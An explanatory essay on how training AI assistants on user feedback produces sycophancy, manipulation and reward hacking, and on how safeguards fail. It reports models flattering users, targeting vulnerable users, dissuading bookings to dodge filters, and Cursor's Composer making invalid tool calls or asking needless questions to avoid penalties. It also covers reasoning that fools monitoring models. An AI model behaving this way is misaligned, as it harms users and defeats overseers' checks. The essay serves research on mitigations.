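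At the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the relationship-avoiding versions more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Yet those who had used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end their stated intention to seek AI companionship in future was about 6 points stronger. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, although nearly twice as many came to both like it and want it more. Relationship-seeking behavior had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

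These effects are modest. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about a sixth of a point per session, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different kinds of AI, but they did not randomize the comparison with almost no AI, which used a separate group who had a single conversation.

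Even so, the results show that a developer's choice of time horizon and feedback signal matters a great deal. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences in single interactions, when relationship-seeking behavior is most attractive. A developer could instead add up engagement ratings over many sessions. If the trends stayed linear, which nobody has tested, the warm versions would still score higher in total until about the sixtieth session. A developer who rewarded return visits might never see the advantage disappear, because growing attachment would bring people back even as they enjoyed the conversations less.

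### Giving every version of the person a veto

Since some influence is good, Carroll and colleagues looked for an objective that would allow it without deciding which version of a person is right. Their proposal, ParetoUD, first keeps only the policies that satisfy

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total as scored throughout by the person in cognitive state θ. They call such policies unambiguously desirable, which is the "UD" in the name. From these it picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy in the set would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

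The difficulty with ParetoUD is that any version of a person can veto almost anything. Under Bob's original preferences, each showing of conspiracy content scores 110 lower than inaction, so the original Bob vetoes it. The tired version of Diana vetoes every nudge. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five examples, ParetoUD selects only the default behavior.

The exception isn't reassuring either. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always falls one short of his target, so he drinks one. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. ParetoUD allows this because every version of Charlie scores it at least as well as inaction. But Charlie scored his old situation at −1, and now that he is more anxious, he scores his new one at −5. ParetoUD compares policies as each version of Charlie would judge them and doesn't penalize the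 AI for making him more anxious. Carroll and colleagues describe this result as hard to assess and acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express a wish about which kind of person to become.

### Making the choice openly

Carroll and colleagues' definitions suggest an order of work for developers, though they don't offer a checklist. The developer first chooses the version of the user whose evaluation counts, then specifies what would have happened without the AI, and finally works out which kinds of influence the training objective rewards. For Alice's assistant, the developer might choose the Alice who made the rule and use what she would eat if she ordered for herself as the baseline. If the objective is her satisfaction after a month, the developer can compare how well honest reminders and soothing replies score by then. If soothing replies score higher, the developer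 needs to change the objective.

Even then, the developer has to make a value judgment. The developer might let Alice cancel her rule after a day's delay and forbid the assistant to argue for canceling it. Someone else might think any delay is insulting to her, and more data about Alice wouldn't show who was right. Carroll and colleagues say they are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes.

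The no-AI baseline is the weakest part of this procedure. It is fairly clear what doing nothing means for a personal trainer, but a social media feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because they expect a feed ranked by upvotes to show it, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. It will be even harder to say what someone who has asked an assistant about everything for several years would have wanted without it. Carroll and colleagues advise developers to be more careful about influence when the baseline is hard to define, which is sensible but still leaves them without a baseline. A developer could instead compare several versions of a product, as Kirk and colleagues did, to learn which one changes people most, but this wouldn't show whether any of them changes people too much.

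A more political objection is that the procedure gives developers a respectable reason to ignore what users say. We know the converted Bob's opinions are a product of manipulation because the example is set up that way. In practice, a company could describe a customer who wants to cancel a subscription as being in an unreliable cognitive state, or decide that Diana's "higher self" is the one who uses the app most. Carroll and colleagues recognize the risk of paternalism in Diana's case, and they warn that companies' economic incentives often conflict with users' well-being. But developers can't give up this power by refusing to choose, because any training objective already favors some version of the user. They would answer the objection better by publishing their choice and letting users challenge it than by leaving it implicit in a click rate.

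Teaching and therapy pose the opposite problem, since people seek them out in order to change. A therapy chatbot that optimized for a client's initial preferences would encourage the unhealthy thinking that brought the client there, and one that avoided all influence would be useless. Consent at the start helps, because a client can agree to have certain beliefs questioned. But people often can't foresee what they will come to value, so a system that relied only on prior consent would rule out some of the best things a teacher does.

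Some critics think this approach gives preferences too large a role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll wrote with Tan Zhi-Xuan, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, rejects the idea that an aligned AI is one that maximizes the satisfaction of its user's preferences, or of everyone's preferences added together. It argues against treating preferences as basic when describing people, learning about them or deciding what an AI should do. The subtitle of *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Zhi-Xuan, describes the alternative as teaching AIs to play roles and respect norms.

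A standard for the dietitian's role lets us judge Alice's case without ranking her past and present selves. A dietitian who wins a patient's gratitude by calming justified fears has done the job badly, whichever version of the patient we ask. But somebody has to write the standard, and the people writing it would have the same dispute about Alice's one-day delay.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, still model preferences but deny that they exist fully formed before the interaction. They argue that preferences have layers, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and that people partly construct them in dealing with technology. Satisfying people's expressed preferences therefore doesn't show whether a system respects their agency or has shaped what they want. Kanwal and Tran propose using control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system on course, to govern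 how preferences develop over time. This accounts for more of Alice's case than a single snapshot of her wishes would. It also makes the paternalism objection more pressing, because a controller needs some specification of how a person's values may develop.

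## How to use feedback from real users, and how safeguards fail

A company with a popular assistant already has millions of user reactions, and collecting them costs almost nothing. It has to decide whether to train on them. OpenAI and Meta both trained on theirs and described the results in 2025.

### Training on users' reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and its sycophancy increased markedly. The company completed the rollout on April 25. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

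Before launch, the offline evaluations were favorable, and so was an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the update because users seemed to like it. Two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

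The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, add sycophancy evaluations and give testers' impressions more weight. It did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

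It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed to the problem, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination.

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of user feedback better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. Users hearted only about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in Meta's live tests.

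The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight hearts received. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
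| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye to people who had not finished, and repeated the goodbye when a user typed gibberish. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version, but about 60% of the rise in goodbyes had already appeared in the moderate version.

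The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and Sharma and colleagues found that conversations about relationships carried some of the highest risks of disempowerment. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized proper refusals. Han and colleagues still consider the approach viable. They suggest rewarding hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high, which should rule out most of the pointless goodbyes.

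Meta's weights also show how adding a new signal can weaken the old ones, even if no one intends to reduce them. In the aggressive version, hearts took 23% of the total weight, so the combined share of helpfulness and safety fell from 100% to 77%. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which hasn't published its weights.

People's preference for agreeable replies varies across datasets and is not simply a liking for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in three sets of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, the preferred reply was more agreeable 8.6 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 points in a set rated by crowdworkers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose designers recruited annotators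 in five countries to capture diverse values. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

The datasets differed more than their averages suggest when users made moral or interpersonal claims that a grader judged invalid. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so how the raters were recruited may not explain the whole difference. Still, developers have some reason to train on commissioned ratings rather than raw votes if they want a model to disagree with people when it should.

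### Filtering what the model learns from

A developer who trains on user feedback anyway will probably want to keep the harmful examples out. In the experiment with simulated users, Williams and colleagues first tried to dilute those examples by mixing two public safety datasets into every round of training. Harmful behavior fell only a little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. They then tried keeping the harmful examples out.

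They then had GPT-4o-mini act as a veto model, which reads each conversation and removes harmful ones before training. There were four main variants:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behavior
- a written list of principles, like a constitution
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations used as examples of what to avoid

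Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant was clearly best, and the benefits of the last two did not add up when they were combined. In his talk, Carroll said every mitigation they tried had failed, which is harsher than the paper's finding that the mitigations were "only partially effective".

The vetoes failed in two ways. In the therapy and political conversations, the veto model recognized most of the harmful replies, but the assistant learned to produce them anyway. In an invented example, the veto removes every reply above level 2 on a 10-point harm scale. A user who wants an excuse to drink rates a level-0 reply 4, a level-1 reply 5 and a level-2 reply 6. The remaining replies are all acceptable, but they teach the model that more encouragement earns higher ratings, without showing it where to stop. In the team's therapy runs, the share of conversations vetoed rose to almost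 100% during training, as the assistant extrapolated to replies that the veto had never let it be rewarded for.

Williams and colleagues conclude from this in their blog post that removing all harmful examples may not be enough if raters consistently prefer the harmless examples that lean slightly toward harm. Such a preference is much harder to check for than harmful examples are.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that a failed booking had gone through, so it learned to discourage people from booking, which the veto model failed to catch. When one simulated user wanted tickets for an international film festival, the assistant said that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Users may never notice that they were talked out of going, whereas they would discover a false confirmation when they arrived.

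A better judge might have recognized this, since GPT-4o-mini is weak by current standards. The judge's instructions matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy. A small Llama model showed about 3 points more inappropriate agreement when trained with judges told to emphasize these values than when trained with judges told to suppress them. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

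*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that reducing sycophancy is fairly simple with a reliable detector of agreement, because training can penalize agreement directly. Keeping the benefits of preference training at the same time is harder. If the detector can't tell whether the user is right, training would also penalize the model for agreeing with true statements, such as that two plus two is four.

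A follow-up study found that a model's existing safety training gave more protection. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters in modified versions of three of the original study's environments. In the therapy-talk environment, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to exploit gameable users, while safety-trained models of that size mostly did not.

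The training method may be part of the explanation. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a harmful reply could be reinforced only if the model was fairly likely to produce it. Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from a large pool of different conversations, which gives a rare harmful reply a better chance of being selected. When Eshuijs and colleagues used training methods that did not rely on the model's own replies, this protection disappeared.

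Larger models were safer in therapy talk, where the prompt cast the model as a therapist and identified vulnerable users. They were more harmful in the other two environments, where the model was a general chatbot and had to infer from users' writing whether they wanted validation. Many commercial assistants are closer to the general chatbot. However, the models were old and small, and half of the simulated users were gameable.

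### Why the tests missed the harm

Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed for the most harmful models trained by Williams and colleagues, who had expected these benchmarks to expose them. The therapy model trained with only 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model, because the benchmark questions contained none of the cues that set off its harmful behavior. Mixing in safety data improved the scores, but the therapy model remained harmful, so a developer could become more confident in a model that is no safer.

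A reader of the blog post suggested including each user's memory when running the evaluations. A team member replied that this would be affordable and would probably catch some but not all of the harm. Asking a language model to judge replies from the training conversations worked for therapy and politics, but only the developer can do this because outsiders don't have the conversations.

Williams and Carroll have since worked on a related method at OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described it in mid-2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real past conversations, removed identifying details and had a candidate model write the next reply. This tests the model on what people actually ask, and the model is less likely to recognize that it is being tested. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time,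 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Outside researchers can get useful estimates by starting from public chat data. But one new reply to an old conversation can't show how a person would change after months with the new model.

Another possible check is to read the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy model to reason privately before replying, and the reasoning almost never led it to avoid the harmful behavior. Usually the model justified its reply as good for the user. In one test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine, and the model concluded that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The training had never used or rewarded written reasoning. Occasionally the model described exploiting someone's vulnerability, but a monitor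 that looks only for bad intentions would miss the more common justifications. Howe and Carroll later found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) that such reasoning can lead a small monitoring model to approve an answer it rejects when given the answer alone.

### Asking for the rating later

If immediate ratings reward false promises, a developer can wait to collect ratings until people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated this approach in *RLHS*. A shopping chatbot advises a simulated customer, who decides whether to buy. Another language model then determines the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K screen the customer needed. The customer rates the chatbot only after learning the outcome.

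The difference lies in whose prediction enters the rating:

immediate rating: expected value given what the customer believes after the chat

hindsight rating: expected value given what the separate simulation predicts

The chatbot can raise the first by misleading the customer, but not the second, because the simulated outcomes don't depend on what the chatbot claimed. In the earlier restaurant example, raters who learned there was no table before scoring would rate the false confirmation well below an honest refusal instead of above it.

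Liang and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on each kind of rating, and tested them with 200 people. Utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
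|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would not have noticed that one model was worse. This is the most encouraging result for any of these safeguards, though shopping for a product with one required feature is an easy case. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

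Hindsight helps little when the assistant persuades Dragan to eat elsewhere, because she still approves after a pleasant dinner. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not show whether the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a purchase. Wrongly talking users out of a purchase resembles the behavior seen in the booking experiment after filtering. A simulation could include the missed film festival only if someone thought to add it.

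Two other papers support collecting later feedback from real people. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that immediate ratings can mislead when consequences are delayed, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes preference datasets that follow people for longer. But waiting longer for feedback can reward slower kinds of influence, just as longer planning horizons can.

### Whether each fix makes the next problem harder to see

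Carroll compared the booking result to whack-a-mole. A developer finds a manipulative behavior and trains it away, but the incentive remains, so another behavior appears that the detector doesn't catch. He worried that repeating this could leave only the subtlest forms of manipulation.

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, is more optimistic. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training the company's Composer model on live users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues accept that this kind of training gives a model more to exploit. But they argue that hacks are less likely to get past people trying to get work done than past a simulation, so each attempted hack becomes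 a "bug report".

The training system originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. The engineers fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples. Later, Composer began asking needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling sharply and changed the reward.

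These examples show that a team can find and fix hacks when they leave a measurable trace. Software can identify a broken tool call with near certainty, and counting edits reveals when a model has stopped making them. Williams and colleagues also used bad conversations as negative examples, with less success, but their filter had the harder task of recognizing manipulation. Cursor says its own monitoring caught the needless questions, so even that case is weak evidence that users will report problems.

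Jackson and colleagues also say their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. Dragan and Carroll's central claim is that it often doesn't. For example, a programmer whose code fails will complain, but a person who enjoys hearing that their family is to blame for everything probably won't.

Carroll's evidence is limited to simulated users and one clear case of a subtler behavior replacing a crude one. Nobody has shown that a long series of fixes ends with undetectable manipulation. Cursor's approach seems reasonable for coding, but Carroll's warning seems the better guide for emotional or personal advice, because user approval can be part of the failure.

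OpenAI has tried using people's reactions to find failures without training on those reactions. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, then look for anything the assistant had done to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro and got one that deleted entire rows, with no warning or backup.

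Worsening mood is used only to select conversations for review, so the model isn't directly rewarded for keeping people cheerful. The judges also found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed. But this search is likely to miss people who leave happy after bad advice, as many did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. A developer could catch some of these cases by also reviewing conversations in which users were unusually pleased, especially conversations about health, money or relationships.

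### What the model knows about the person rating it

Carroll's most practical takeaway was that any memory or information a model has about individual raters lets it exploit their weaknesses. Williams and colleagues note that this can apply even to paid annotators, because those who chat with the model before rating it reveal things about themselves.

Memory can also cause harm without further training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised such agreement, even when the personality was someone else's. A long but impersonal text slightly lowered it.

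An audience member asked Carroll whether a developer could train a model to identify gameable users and exclude their ratings. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the manipulative model's reasoning sometimes identified what made a user vulnerable, but he said he needed to think about it more. Such a classifier would also identify the people easiest to manipulate, so a company would need to guard it carefully. Excluding these users would not help with blind spots that everyone shares, such as being unable to see that a booking failed.

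### A checklist for teams

Dragan and Carroll directly recommend only the first of these checks, in their paper with Williams. The others are inferences from their results, and other researchers support some of them.

- Inspect the training distribution. Read flagged replies from the conversations used in training, and build evaluations from those conversations. Including users' memory in the evaluations is a blog reader's suggestion that the team thought feasible.
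- Break results down by user group. This is an inference from the finding that a model can target 2% of users while treating the rest well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend something similar for preference data, separating cases by whether the user's claim is valid and how open the user seems to disagreement.
- Limit what the model knows about its raters. This is an inference from Carroll's takeaway about memory. A team could leave profiles out of the conversations it uses for training on ratings, at some cost to personalization.
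- Check delayed outcomes. This is an inference from Dragan and Carroll's account of shortsighted feedback, and Liang and colleagues tested a version of it. A team should also record what people wanted at the start, since a later rating can't reveal whether the assistant changed it.
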